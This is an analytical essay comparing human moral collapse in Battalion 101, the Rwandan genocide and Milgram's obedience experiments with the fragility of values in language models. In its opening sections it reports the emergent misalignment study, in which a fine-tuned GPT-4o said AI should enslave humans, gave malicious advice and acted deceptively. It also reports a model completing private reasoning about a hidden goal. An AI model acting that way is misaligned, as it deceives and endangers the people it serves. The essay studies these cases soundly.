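# Human moral collapse and the fragility of values in language models

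## What is being compared

Moral collapse is a fast, widespread change in which people commit or come to approve of grave harm that their own norms had forbidden. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect it of them. A value is something an agent treats as worth pursuing or protecting whether or not anyone else does. A person can drop a norm very quickly once everyone nearby drops it, but it is much less obvious that people lose values that way.

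Germany's transition from the Weimar Republic to the Nazi regime is a standard example of human moral collapse. In *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots*, Doering and Norman describe how quickly professional ethics changed, until professionals could defend the forced sterilisation and killing of people with disabilities as a service to the nation's "health". Other well-known cases are the shootings by Reserve Police Battalion 101 in occupied Poland and the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

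The example from language models dates from 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure computer code written without warning the user. According to their abstract, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the retrained model answered questions unrelated to code by asserting that AI should enslave humans. It also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, though not every time. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

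### How a chat model is made

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given the context, which is the n tokens so far. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

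In pre-training, the first stage, developers have the network predict the next token across an enormous body of human writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, until its predictions improve. The resulting base model will continue almost any kind of text, such as a chess game, a recipe or a quarrel on a web forum. Predicting text well takes considerable skill. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that correctly continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some grasp of how to multiply.

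A developer can make a base model act as a rough assistant using only a prompt, which is text placed in the context before the model's answer. The prompt introduces a helpful assistant and a user and shows how they usually talk. One early version used fourteen sample conversations. The network still predicts text exactly as before, but the most likely continuation is now something a helpful assistant would say.

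After pre-training, commercial developers post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters to make the answers they prefer more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. Human raters or another model judge the answers. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pre-trained network. Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples of one limited kind, such as insecure code.

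Someone can make a chat model misbehave through fine-tuning or through a prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. A prompt leaves the parameters unchanged and works only while it is in the context. Comparisons with people tend to blur this difference. What a user types is at least roughly like what an experimenter says to a volunteer, whereas fine-tuning has no close human counterpart. The nearest is perhaps indoctrination, but a person can notice indoctrination and argue back.

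### Personas and the Assistant

A persona is a character with coherent traits and aims that a language model can simulate. It may be a real politician, a fictional villain or a film robot. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants the same job. The model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and writing a lukewarm reference. To produce that, it had to keep track of what Linda believed and what David wanted.

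The persona selection model is a hypothesis about what post-training does with these characters. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave it its name in February 2026 and put it as two claims:

1. During pre-training a language model learns to simulate many different personas, based on the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text.
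2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one particular persona, the Assistant, and a user of a chatbot is mainly interacting with that character.

The Assistant is therefore a character, distinct from both the network and the product that a company sells. Marks and colleagues think it risky to ascribe beliefs or values to the network but reasonable to ascribe them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what David wants without ascribing desires to the page. On their account, a training example is evidence about the character. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably not a kind and honest helper, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. They are unsure how fully this account explains chatbots, and they leave open whether the network has its own aims behind the character.

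They also credit several people who had the idea before them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed the core of it on a small scale. He invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believed a set of propositions A, some believed a different set B, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles had a single author, and nothing in the text identified him. He then trained a small network to predict the articles. Halfway through an article, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state could recover the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set that state by hand to the average for authors of type A, the network wrote type-A propositions 89 per cent of the time.

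This experiment is useful because the network kept to one author's beliefs within an article but contradicted itself freely across the encyclopedia. Andreas concludes that nobody could sensibly treat the network as a whole as an agent with a view of its own. He also warns that his results don't show that language models are human-like in any general sense, only that they can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts.

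Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of the network as a simulator and of the characters as simulacra that it runs. Shanahan and colleagues used that idea to correct their own comparison with acting. An actor in a scripted play has studied one part in advance, whereas a language model has a range of characters that would fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation continues. An improviser is therefore the better comparison. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist emphasized how little anyone had specified about the assistant character at first, a gap that models then filled partly with what people had written about language models.

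### Two senses of value fragility

The phrase "value fragility" already refers to a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a future steered by goals even slightly different from human ones would contain almost nothing worth having. For example, goals that left out boredom might lead to one excellent experience replayed for ever, and goals that left out consciousness might lead to a flourishing civilisation with nobody to enjoy it.

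The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reconstructs the argument behind this. Let U measure what is truly valuable and let V be a slightly wrong version of U. Over the familiar range of outcomes the two go together, so that more V usually brings more U. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, in which the correlation breaks down. The outcome with the highest V of all is then no better, by the measure U, than an outcome picked at random:

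E[U | V is at its maximum] ≈ E[U]

A random arrangement of matter has almost no value. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, since it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. He relays Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special cases of being "slightly different". He also observes that the argument applies to humans as well as machines, because people differ from one another too. If small differences are fatal under extreme optimisation, most people would bring about what others consider a catastrophe if they optimised that hard.

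All of that concerns what happens when a powerful agent pursues the wrong target. In moral collapse, value fragility means how easily an agent's values can be dislodged or lose their influence on what it does. Neither sense implies the other. A machine could pursue a slightly wrong goal indefinitely, which is the outcome Yudkowsky fears, without its values ever being dislodged. A conscientious doctor's values could be excellent but fragile enough that the doctor is signing sterilisation orders within a year.

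The two theses are related in one way. Carlsmith takes the first to an absurd conclusion, in which reading a book or getting indigestion might slightly change a person's values and so ruin the future. He means this as a warning about the thesis, but it also shows how the two would combine. The closer Yudkowsky is to being right, the more harm would come from shifting a value even a little.

### Three strengths of the likeness

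Someone who says that language models collapse morally as people do may be claiming any of three things.

The most modest claim is that the behaviour of people and models looks alike. An agent that used to refuse some harmful act quickly comes to perform or recommend it. Records and transcripts are enough to check this.

A stronger claim is that the causes are also alike. An order from an authority, or a long series of small steps, may bring about the change in people and in models by a similar process. To test this, researchers would have to experiment on both, removing the suspected cause to see whether the harmful conduct goes away.

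The boldest claim is that people and models both have a character suited to their surroundings, which gives way to another character when the surroundings change. On this view, neither has many fixed goals, meaning aims that an agent keeps pursuing, and protects from change, across contexts.

Evidence that people and language models behave alike does not establish the claim about how agents hold values, or even that the behaviour has similar causes. Shanahan and colleagues give an example. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022 may say that France are the champions. A person who had missed the news would sincerely say the same. The model's mistake "arises for a different reason", because the network is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

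Language models learn from human writing, so one would expect their conduct to resemble human conduct even if the underlying processes were different. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a line of private reasoning about a secret goal that it must not reveal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock example of a runaway machine's goal. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training encouraged this goal, and think it came from stories about such machines. The training text is also full of war novels, trial transcripts and perpetrators' excuses. A model that behaves convincingly like a perpetrator may be drawing on these, so the resemblance is much weaker evidence of a shared underlying process than it would be if the model had never read about perpetrators.

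The game of twenty questions, an example from Shanahan and colleagues, helps illustrate how an agent holds a value. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chat model told to think of an object need not choose one. It can give answers consistent with its earlier ones and, at the end, name an object that fits them. The two transcripts can be identical. The difference shows only when the user regenerates the model's last answer and the model names a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues had mainly base models in mind, and they concede that a hidden written note would solve the problem. Models that reason in writing before they answer can now make such a note. Like the transcript, a long record of decent answers doesn't show whether there is a commitment behind them, and neither does a sudden burst of vicious answers.

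The human evidence has the same gap. A person who gives way under pressure may have lost a value, or may still hold it and be miserable about acting against it, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

Kind (2025) argues in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people are more like language models than they seem, because one person also plays several characters. People improvise on stage and speak differently in different company, and in dissociative identity disorder different identities take over at different times. Even speaking as oneself, she argues, is in a sense speaking as a character one has chosen. These examples are a fair reminder that the human self is less solid than it feels, but they do not show that there is nothing underneath the characters. A person who changes character keeps the same body, with its hunger and its fear of being shut out, and builds each new character around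 needs like those.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Few writers who compare human moral collapse with language models make the strongest of these claims, and some worry more about the user than about the model.

Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* begins with Stanley Milgram's 1961 experiments at Yale, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because a man in a technician's coat told them to continue. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy later reviewed the recordings and found that volunteers who continued to the maximum shock had broken the experiment's procedure more often than those who eventually refused. Robbins uses this finding to distinguish obedience from alignment. A volunteer who skips required steps but keeps pressing the switch is doing what the experimenter appears to want without serving the experiment.

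Robbins explains this by analogy with language models. The printed instructions resemble early tokens in a context. They stay on the desk, but each time the volunteer skips a step and the experimenter says nothing, the silence becomes newer context and carries more weight. This is a metaphor that uses models to explain people, and no experiment on models supports it. When the essay turns to AI products, the chatbot takes the experimenter's role. A tired user stops checking the output, the system raises no objection, and the user's standards slip. Robbins asks whether a system should align with the careful user at the start of the session or the worn-out one at the end. Robbins does not claim that models' own values collapse.

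Doering and Norman wrote their essay as fellows of a programme that takes young professionals to Auschwitz to study professional ethics. They ask how an educated society could so quickly exchange its moral values for far worse ones, and whether chatbots take a stable moral position at all. They fear that a chatbot will quietly adopt the framing of a user who is already reasoning towards something bad, and so help normalise it.

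Doering and Norman's experiment tested something milder. They gave several models ethical dilemmas in different but equivalent wordings, each in a single exchange, and counted how often a model made the same recommendation. In one dilemma, a student who has fallen ill asks her collaborator, who finished their paper alone, for first authorship. GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA-3, DeepSeek and Qwen gave the same recommendation every time. Mixtral's recommendation varied, and GPT-3.5-turbo's agreement rate fell to 0.73. If anything, this is evidence that the models are steady, although most of them date from 2024 or earlier. It is also only weakly relevant to the question Doering and Norman began with, because reworded questions were not what changed German doctors' ethics. A test in which a user argues against the model over many turns would be more relevant, and they describe that as future work.

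Zvi comes closest to comparing people and models directly. He writes that models retrained on insecure code become "antinormative", meaning that they do whatever seems superficially worst. He insists that people also choose the wrong act because it is wrong, and do it where others can see. Sometimes they do it because a group demands cruelty as proof of loyalty, or because they want to show that they care only about the goal, which doing right would leave in doubt. Both motives need an audience, and it is hard to see whom a retrained model would be trying to impress. Zvi notes that the model's deceptions are not strategic and are not really meant to fool anyone.

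A remark by Ben Hoffman, which Zvi quotes, suggests how a human motive might still get into the model. In human writing, bad code and bad behaviour may often both come from somebody's wish to spoil things on purpose, and a network that compresses the writing would store them together. The human motive would then be a real cause of the model's behaviour, but an indirect one that reached it through the writing. This is a guess, and Zvi says his own reading of the experiment could be very wrong.

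Antinormativity also fits the German case badly. The professionals whom Doering and Norman describe changed what "health" meant until killing patients could count as serving it; they did not flaunt their wickedness. A model that answers an unrelated question by recommending the enslavement of humanity has not reached that answer through any such redefinition.

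## How fast and how far norms gave way in genocides

### Józefów, July 1942

Reserve Police Battalion 101 left Hamburg for occupied Poland on 20 June 1942. On 13 July, at the village of Józefów, its men shot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the day from the files of Hamburg prosecutors, who interrogated 210 of the battalion's roughly 500 men in the 1960s and early 1970s. In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) finds nothing in the men's backgrounds that would have made them seem suited to mass killing. Their average age was 39, and they had grown up before the Nazis took power. Most were dockers, lorry drivers, salesmen and the like from one of the least Nazified cities in Germany. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

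At dawn the commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gave the men their orders in tears. He said that he disliked the orders, that they came from above, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he told the older men that anyone who did not feel up to the task could step out. When one man did, his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve more men came forward and turned in their rifles. In all, roughly one man in forty stepped out. A reserve lieutenant who owned a timber business had asked for other duties the day before and got them.

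More men dropped out as the day went on. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty before the shooting started, and others stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. One man shot an old woman and could not continue. Another asked to stop when he discovered that his second victim was a German, a mother from Kassel. Officers excused several who had begun to miss on purpose. In *Ordinary Men*, his 1992 book on the battalion, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the men, and certainly no more than 20, refused or evaded the shooting, while the rest continued until dusk.

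After that the killing became easier for them. The battalion moved to the northern part of the Lublin district, where it mainly emptied ghettos and forced the inhabitants onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps usually did the most brutal part. The policemen also went on what they called "Jew hunts", patrols that searched the forests for people who had escaped the round-ups and shot them on sight. By the end of 1942 almost no Jews were left alive in the area. For small shootings the officers asked for volunteers or picked men they knew to be willing, and a core of increasingly enthusiastic killers came forward. A larger group shot when assigned to but did not seek it out. *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (Caspar, 2024) puts the battalion's eventual toll at about 38,000 people shot and 83,000 dead in total, including those it deported.

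Most of the men had never been in battle, so wartime brutality does not explain how the killing began. Browning argues that what they did at Józefów brutalised them.

### Rwanda, April to July 1994

Rwanda had a large Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of around 8 per cent. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of descendants of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda and started a civil war. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. State officials then led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi, which lasted until the RPF won the war and swore in a new government on 19 July. Most scholars put the death toll at around 800,000, according to a 2017 Science News report, though estimates start at 500,000.

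The killing in Rwanda started at different times in different places. In *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, McDoom (2005) traced how it began in four cells, the smallest units of local government.

| Cell | Part of Rwanda | Killing began in the cell | Tutsi residents | Tutsi killed | Tutsi married to Hutu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinigi | North | 1991 | 35 | 8 (the rest fled) | 0% |
| Nkuli | North | 7 April 1994 | 60 | 53 | 3% |
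| Maraba | South | 19 April 1994 | 84 | 58 | 21% |
| Shyanda | South | 24 April 1994 | 72 | 61 | 12% |

In Nkuli, Rwanda, a local official led villagers, party extremists and soldiers from a nearby camp against the Tutsi on the morning after the president's death in April 1994. Within two days nearly all the Tutsi there were dead. Norms gave way much more slowly in the south. In Maraba, Hutu and Tutsi guests attended the baptism of a Tutsi child on 10 April, and the burgomaster, who headed the commune, appealed for calm. On 17 April the interim president visited, and the radio announced the removal of the regional prefect, a Tutsi who had opposed the killing. The burgomaster changed sides that evening, and two days later local men were forming attack groups.

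Shyanda changed even more abruptly. For two weeks Hutu and Tutsi villagers patrolled together at night, because they could see houses burning on the neighbouring hills and did not know who was setting the fires. On 22 and 23 April the burgomaster's assistants led looting raids on Tutsi homes nearby, and the next morning they came to the cell and demanded to know where its Tutsi were. A butcher who had long hated Tutsi organised the search parties. Almost all the 41 Tutsi killed inside the cell died on a single day.

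### How many took part

Earlier estimates of the number of perpetrators in the Rwandan genocide ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which is more than the adult Hutu population. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, sought a better estimate by interviewing 210 prisoners in 15 prisons. All had confessed and been sentenced, so they had less reason to lie than people awaiting trial. He counted as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, whether or not that person struck a blow.

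Straus asked each prisoner how many people had been in his attack and how many cells they came from. The average was 22 attackers per cell. He estimated that genocide took place in 5,852 cells, which gives about 129,000 people. But that counts only one attack per cell, and the membership of the groups changed from day to day, so he raised the figure to between 30 and 35 per cell and added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen:

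(30 to 35) × 5,852 + 10,000 ≈ 186,000 to 215,000

After reducing his estimate for communes that had few Tutsi or that the RPF captured early, Straus settled on 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 per cent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. The step from 22 to more than 30 greatly affects the result, and Straus acknowledges that he knew of no systematic way to calculate it. A rough check against the number of prisoners and the acquittal rate gave a similar total, but it depended on a guess about how many perpetrators were dead, abroad or still free. McDoom later arrived at a similar number, about 200,000, which he put at around one in five Hutu men, and he asks why the other four in five didn't take part.

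Most of the participants probably killed few people or none. Straus's prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. As an illustration, he supposes that 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate and that 500,000 people died. The ordinary participants would then account for a quarter of the deaths, and some 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots for the rest. The prisoners may have understated their killings, but they would have had to do so very heavily for ordinary participants to account for most of the deaths. The political scientist Cyanne Loyle told Science News that researchers had studied people who "killed on the sidelines" while better-armed bands, many of whose members later fled abroad, carried out the largest massacres.

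Counting attackers also leaves out much of what people did. In the cells McDoom studied, villagers who never joined an attack watched roadblocks, denounced Tutsi in hiding and stopped others from fleeing. More than a hundred people in Shyanda helped bury one group of victims, and the man who described the burial said they did it to keep dogs from the bodies. If moral collapse means that most people killed, it did not happen in Rwanda or in any other genocide on this scale that Straus compares it with. Rwanda does fit a broader definition that includes tolerating the killing and helping without joining attacks, although nobody has been able to count the people who did that.

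### Coercion, comrades and hatred

Germans on trial for such killings usually said they had no choice. Browning points out that in 45 years of trials, no defendant or defence lawyer could document a single case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the dire punishment they claimed to have feared. Some defendants made the better argument that they had sincerely believed refusal was dangerous, even if it wasn't. That is hard to accept for Battalion 101, whose men had watched their commander, Trapp, protect the first man to step out. The lieutenant with the timber business refused all further actions against Jews and made no secret of his disgust. He returned to Hamburg in November and was later promoted. Less privileged refusers got extra guard duty and other unpleasant assignments. When asked in court about Trapp's offer, many of the men who hadn't refused said they hadn't heard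 it or couldn't remember it.

Browning thinks the stronger pressure came from the other men. Many of the policemen admitted to feeling this pressure, and one said he had not wanted his comrades to consider him a coward. Browning argues that such admissions deserve extra weight because a defendant gains nothing by saying he went along with his friends, whereas pleading orders shifts the blame to someone else. He takes this point from Stanley Milgram's work on obedience, and concludes that conformity probably mattered even more than the men conceded.

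Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and disagreed with Browning. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), he argued that the men killed because they shared a hatred of Jews long established in German culture, and that they needed little pressure to do so. The two differ partly over the men's testimony: Goldhagen discounted most of what they said in their own favour, including their claims of reluctance, while Browning was willing to use such claims with care.

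Browning has evidence against indoctrination as the main cause. He read about two hundred issues of the weekly circulars that the police leadership produced for its men's ideological education, and found that they gave relatively little space to Jews. The only article for reservists, from September 1942, was written as if their main problem was boredom, though Battalion 101 had already carried out two mass shootings. The circulars' content doesn't count against Goldhagen's explanation, because the hatred he described was supposed to be older than the circulars and not depend on them. There is almost no testimony about antisemitism itself, because the interrogators hardly asked about it and the policemen did not bring it up. Browning admits that he cannot tell whether they were silent because it had not moved them or because it had moved them too much.

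Trapp's offer greatly weakens the claim that the men were coerced, but it doesn't show why they stayed. A man might have stayed in line because he was ashamed to leave or because he saw nothing wrong with the order. The reasons given by those who refused are a little more informative. Two of them said that they had trades or businesses to go back to and did not care about promotion in the police. The lieutenant added that he had known many Jews through his work, and he was the only one who mentioned Jews when explaining himself.

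Browning's position is also closer to Goldhagen's than the contrast between peer pressure and hatred suggests. He thinks that war and racial stereotypes had already led the policemen to feel no obligations to Jews. That left much less resistance for pressure from comrades to overcome. It seems very doubtful that the same men would have shot 1,500 Hamburg Protestants to avoid looking weak.

In *The Order of Genocide* (2006), Straus treats ethnicity as a background condition of the Rwandan genocide and gives much less weight than earlier writers to hatred, ideology and hate radio. He stresses fear instead, arguing that the war and the president's assassination made Hutu afraid of the RPF, and that once the killing began they had reason to fear other Hutu too. Shaw (2007), in *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide*, writes that by the prisoners' accounts, the RPF threat and the president's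 death did much to motivate the local instigators, while most of their followers were more afraid of intimidation and violence from their own side. Shaw therefore places Straus with Browning and against Goldhagen.

The danger of refusing is less clear in Rwanda than in the German case. McDoom found that the penalty in the places he studied was nearly always a fine or the loss of property, and he found no one whom the attackers had killed for refusing to take part or for hiding Tutsi. One man told Caspar's team that he had stayed out by paying 21,000 Rwandan francs. But Straus writes that the killers also murdered Hutu who refused, and another of Caspar's interviewees said that they killed his father after finding somebody hidden in the family's home. A farmer who had heard of one such case could sincerely fear for his life even where the usual penalty was a fine. Many Rwandans may therefore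 be telling the truth when they say they took part because they feared being killed, a plea that fails for Battalion 101.

McDoom argues that mass participation needed both a signal from officials whom people still regarded as legitimate and an audience that already believed certain things, so he rejects simple obedience and simple hatred as explanations. Rwandan schools had taught that Tutsi kings oppressed the Hutu until the revolution of 1959. Extremist broadcasters could present the RPF as the return of those kings because their listeners already knew the story. McDoom thinks propaganda mattered chiefly because it connected this old grievance to a current war.

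After the signal, people joined for different reasons, and one person's reasons could change within weeks. A Maraba man who had not taken part recalled that villagers were forced to go at first but later went willingly because they could get property. More of them went when the target was rich, and over twenty went to attack one family that owned many cows.

Personal ties also influenced who took part. In interviews with 130 Rwandans, McDoom found that perpetrators clustered in families, and the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found in court records that people whose siblings had been convicted were especially likely to have killed. Caspar cites the political scientist Lee Ann Fujii to support the view that authority and group conformity mattered more than ethnic hatred. But Nyseth Brehm also found the fewest killings in communes with high rates of marriage and employment, and suspects that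 people there knew and trusted one another and discouraged the violence. She compared whole communes, so her figures don't show which individuals held back or why. It is also unclear why perpetrators clustered in families, since a man might have followed his brother out of loyalty or fear, or the two might have grown up with the same opinions.

### How far to believe the perpetrators

Nearly everything known about motives comes from people who had reason to distort the truth. Straus says he trusts the answers about motive, relations with Tutsi neighbours and the crimes themselves least. He trusts the answers about the size of the attack groups more, because he did not ask anyone to name the other members. His participation figures are therefore more reliable than his explanation of why people took part.

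In 2021 Caspar's team interviewed released perpetrators in two Rwandan districts and analysed the answers of 49 who admitted their crimes. Thirty-three said that the "bad government" had told them to do it, ten said that somebody had forced them, nine blamed the attack group, four mentioned looting and only two said that they had killed Tutsi because of their race. These answers may understate the role of ethnic hatred. The respondents had been through the courts and prison and now lived under a government that the RPF had founded, so blaming the old government was the safest thing they could say. Caspar calls obedience a perfect excuse for anyone who wants to kill without feeling too guilty.

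In Cambodia, she interviewed 60 former members of the Khmer Rouge, under whose rule more than a million people died between 1975 and 1979. All of them denied having hurt anybody, including the ten who had been soldiers or prison guards.

McDoom asked people why they had personally joined night patrols or roadblocks, and 57 per cent said that it was the law or an obligation, while 20 per cent mentioned physical threats. When he asked why other people had joined the attack groups, 40 per cent said for material gain and only 19 per cent mentioned the law. McDoom takes this to mean that people explain their own conduct by necessity and other people's by self-interest. That is plausible, but the two questions were about different activities. Patrols were compulsory in many places, and people had less to gain from standing at a roadblock than from joining an attack, so part of the gap may reflect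 a real difference in motives.

### What changed

Conduct changed, and the dates are not in serious dispute. It is harder to say whether anything else did.

The best evidence that a public norm changed comes from southern Rwanda. Villagers in Shyanda who had been guarding their hill together with Tutsi neighbours were hunting those neighbours within days of learning that the burgomaster's office supported the attackers. They had learned which conduct the authorities would now back and which they would punish, but nothing suggests that they had learned anything new about their neighbours. McDoom writes of a "new and unstable norm" taking hold. He concedes that he has no cell in which the burgomaster held out, so he cannot show that the peace would have lasted. The closest case is Giti, the only commune under government control where Straus found no genocide. But Shaw reports that the RPF's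 arrival in a neighbouring commune interrupted the slide into violence there, so Giti doesn't show what local leaders could have achieved without it.

The rule against shooting women and children seems to have survived at Józefów, though weakened. The men had found a way around it without ever having to declare it void. Trapp had invited them to say that they were not up to the task, and most of those who dropped out put it that way. One told his lieutenant that he was "very weak". Pleading weakness let a man leave without accusing those who stayed. Afterwards the battalion made it taboo even to talk about the massacre, which would be odd if the men had come to think such killing acceptable.

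Private beliefs may not have needed to change. In McDoom's survey, 71 per cent of Hutu respondents said that during the war they had regarded all Tutsi as the enemy, including those inside the country, and the north and south hardly differed. Yet southerners had been marrying Tutsi and drinking with them. McDoom argues that people could resent the Tutsi as a group while liking the ones they knew. Seventy-three per cent of southern Hutu thought that the old kings had favoured Tutsi in general, but only 47 per cent thought that the Tutsi in their own cell had enjoyed special treatment. If he is right, the hostile belief already existed but had little influence on how people treated their neighbours until April 1994. Of 111 perpetrators he counted in the south, five had been married to Tutsi women. However, the survey took place eight or nine years after the genocide, and some respondents may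 have said they had seen Tutsi as the enemy in order to present murder as self-defence.

The best evidence about people's underlying values would be what they did when nobody was watching. Former policemen told many stories of being alone when they found infants or Jews in hiding, and not shooting them. If these stories are true, the men who shot on command still cared at least somewhat about not killing. But a defendant would tell such a story whether or not it was true. The volunteers for the firing squads and the Maraba attack groups are evidence against such reluctance. The Maraba groups met almost every morning through May and June, long after officials had given their signal, and orders alone don't explain that persistence. It could have come from changed values, earlier hatreds, or just habit and the prospect of loot.

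The policemen's visible horror is weaker evidence of conscience than it appears. One man ran into the forest and vomited, another woke at night firing his gun into the barracks ceiling, and most drank heavily. Yet the same men later put thousands of people on trains to Treblinka and spoke of it with detachment, because they had only been "in the police cordon". Someone who objected to killing should have minded the deportations too. Much of the horror seems to have been a reaction to blood at close range, and it faded once others did the killing out of sight. One policeman said that only years later did he begin to consider that what he had done was not right.

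### How sudden it was

The intervals in these cases, 23 days from Hamburg to Józefów and between one and 18 days in Rwanda, are accurate but slightly misleading, because killing began fastest where people had been preparing for it longest. In the north of Rwanda, soldiers and villagers had been arresting, watching and sometimes murdering Tutsi since the RPF's invasion in 1990. In 1993 they burned a family of seven alive in the cell next to Nkuli. When the president died, the same people resumed the attacks, now with the aim of leaving no Tutsi alive.

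The south offers better evidence of a sudden collapse. McDoom found no earlier state campaign against Tutsi in his two southern cells, and 56 per cent of the southerners he asked thought relations had been good up to the genocide. Even so, southerners had gone through the same school system as northerners and had lived for three and a half years in a country at war. Neighbours became attackers within days, but they drew on ideas they had been learning since primary school.

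By the summer of 1942, the policemen of Battalion 101 had lived under Nazi rule for nine years. Police training by then included a month of "ideological education", with race as its first topic. Some had already taken part in persecution, without killing anyone. In the autumn of 1941 they had guarded the building in Hamburg where the authorities assembled the city's Jews for deportation, and a few had escorted the trains to Łódź, Riga and Minsk. Several remembered meeting Jews from Hamburg and Bremen at Józefów.

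## Obedience under step-by-step pressure

Orders, pressure from comrades, fear and old hatreds all pushed people towards killing in Poland and Rwanda, and historians cannot rerun the events with one of these removed. Stanley Milgram could partly separate the effect of orders in his experiments at Yale, because his volunteers had no quarrel with the victim and little to fear from refusing. Browning drew on these experiments for part of his argument. Researchers have since put language models through versions of the same procedure.

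### Milgram's procedure

In June 1961 a Connecticut newspaper ran an advertisement offering four dollars for an hour's help with a study of memory. Acento's *Las lecciones del estudio Milgram, el perturbador experimento sobre la obediencia ciega* recounts that the advertisement invited factory workers, barbers, businessmen and others, with no special education needed. Forty men took part in the first experiment. Each met an experimenter in a lab coat and an actor posing as a second volunteer. The experimenter said he was studying how punishment affects learning, and that the man would be the teacher and the actor the learner.

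*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) follows Milgram's 1963 account of the experiment. The teacher saw the learner strapped into an "electric chair" in an adjacent room, then sat down at a panel with 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. He tested the learner's memory and had to give a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. Silence counted as a wrong answer. The learner received no real shocks and followed a script. He didn't protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again after 315 volts and then stopped responding, so the teacher was required to give another shock after every further question.

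When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set prods, which Robbins quotes: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth prod or reached the top of the panel.

Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300, and nine of the 14 who refused did so at 300 or 315, the two levels at which the learner pounded on the wall. The voltage had risen steadily from the start, so these men seem to have reacted to the learner more than to the voltage.

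Later researchers have used milder versions of Milgram's experiment that end the session at a much lower shock. Jerry Burger found in 2009 that 70 per cent of his volunteers went as far as the procedure allowed, and Tomasz Grzyb found in 2015 that 90 per cent did so in Poland. These volunteers didn't have to go as far as Milgram's, so the figures don't show that people have become more obedient.

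### How much the result varied

Milgram's famous 65 per cent obedience rate comes from one version of his experiment. He ran 23 versions between August 1961 and May 1962, with 780 people altogether. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 subjects did so. Results differed widely between versions.

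| What the subject faced | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Learner pounds on the wall but does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner shouts protests from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Same as the previous row, but all subjects are women | 26 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Subject holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
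| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Subject chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

Many of these samples are small. Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, and 26 people finished the first time and 20 the second, a gap that could easily be chance. Pooling the versions helps. Haslam and colleagues coded them for 14 properties and found that eight made a reliable difference. Subjects obeyed less when the experimenter was far away, gave no explicit direction, lacked a scientist's standing or had a colleague who contradicted him. They also obeyed less when other teachers rebelled and when the learner was physically close or someone they knew. They obeyed more when somebody else pressed the switch.

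These figures give no sign that participants obeyed less when the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start. Knowing about the danger apparently mattered less than having to touch the person. Similarly, the policemen who were sick at the Józefów shootings were untroubled by the deportation trains.

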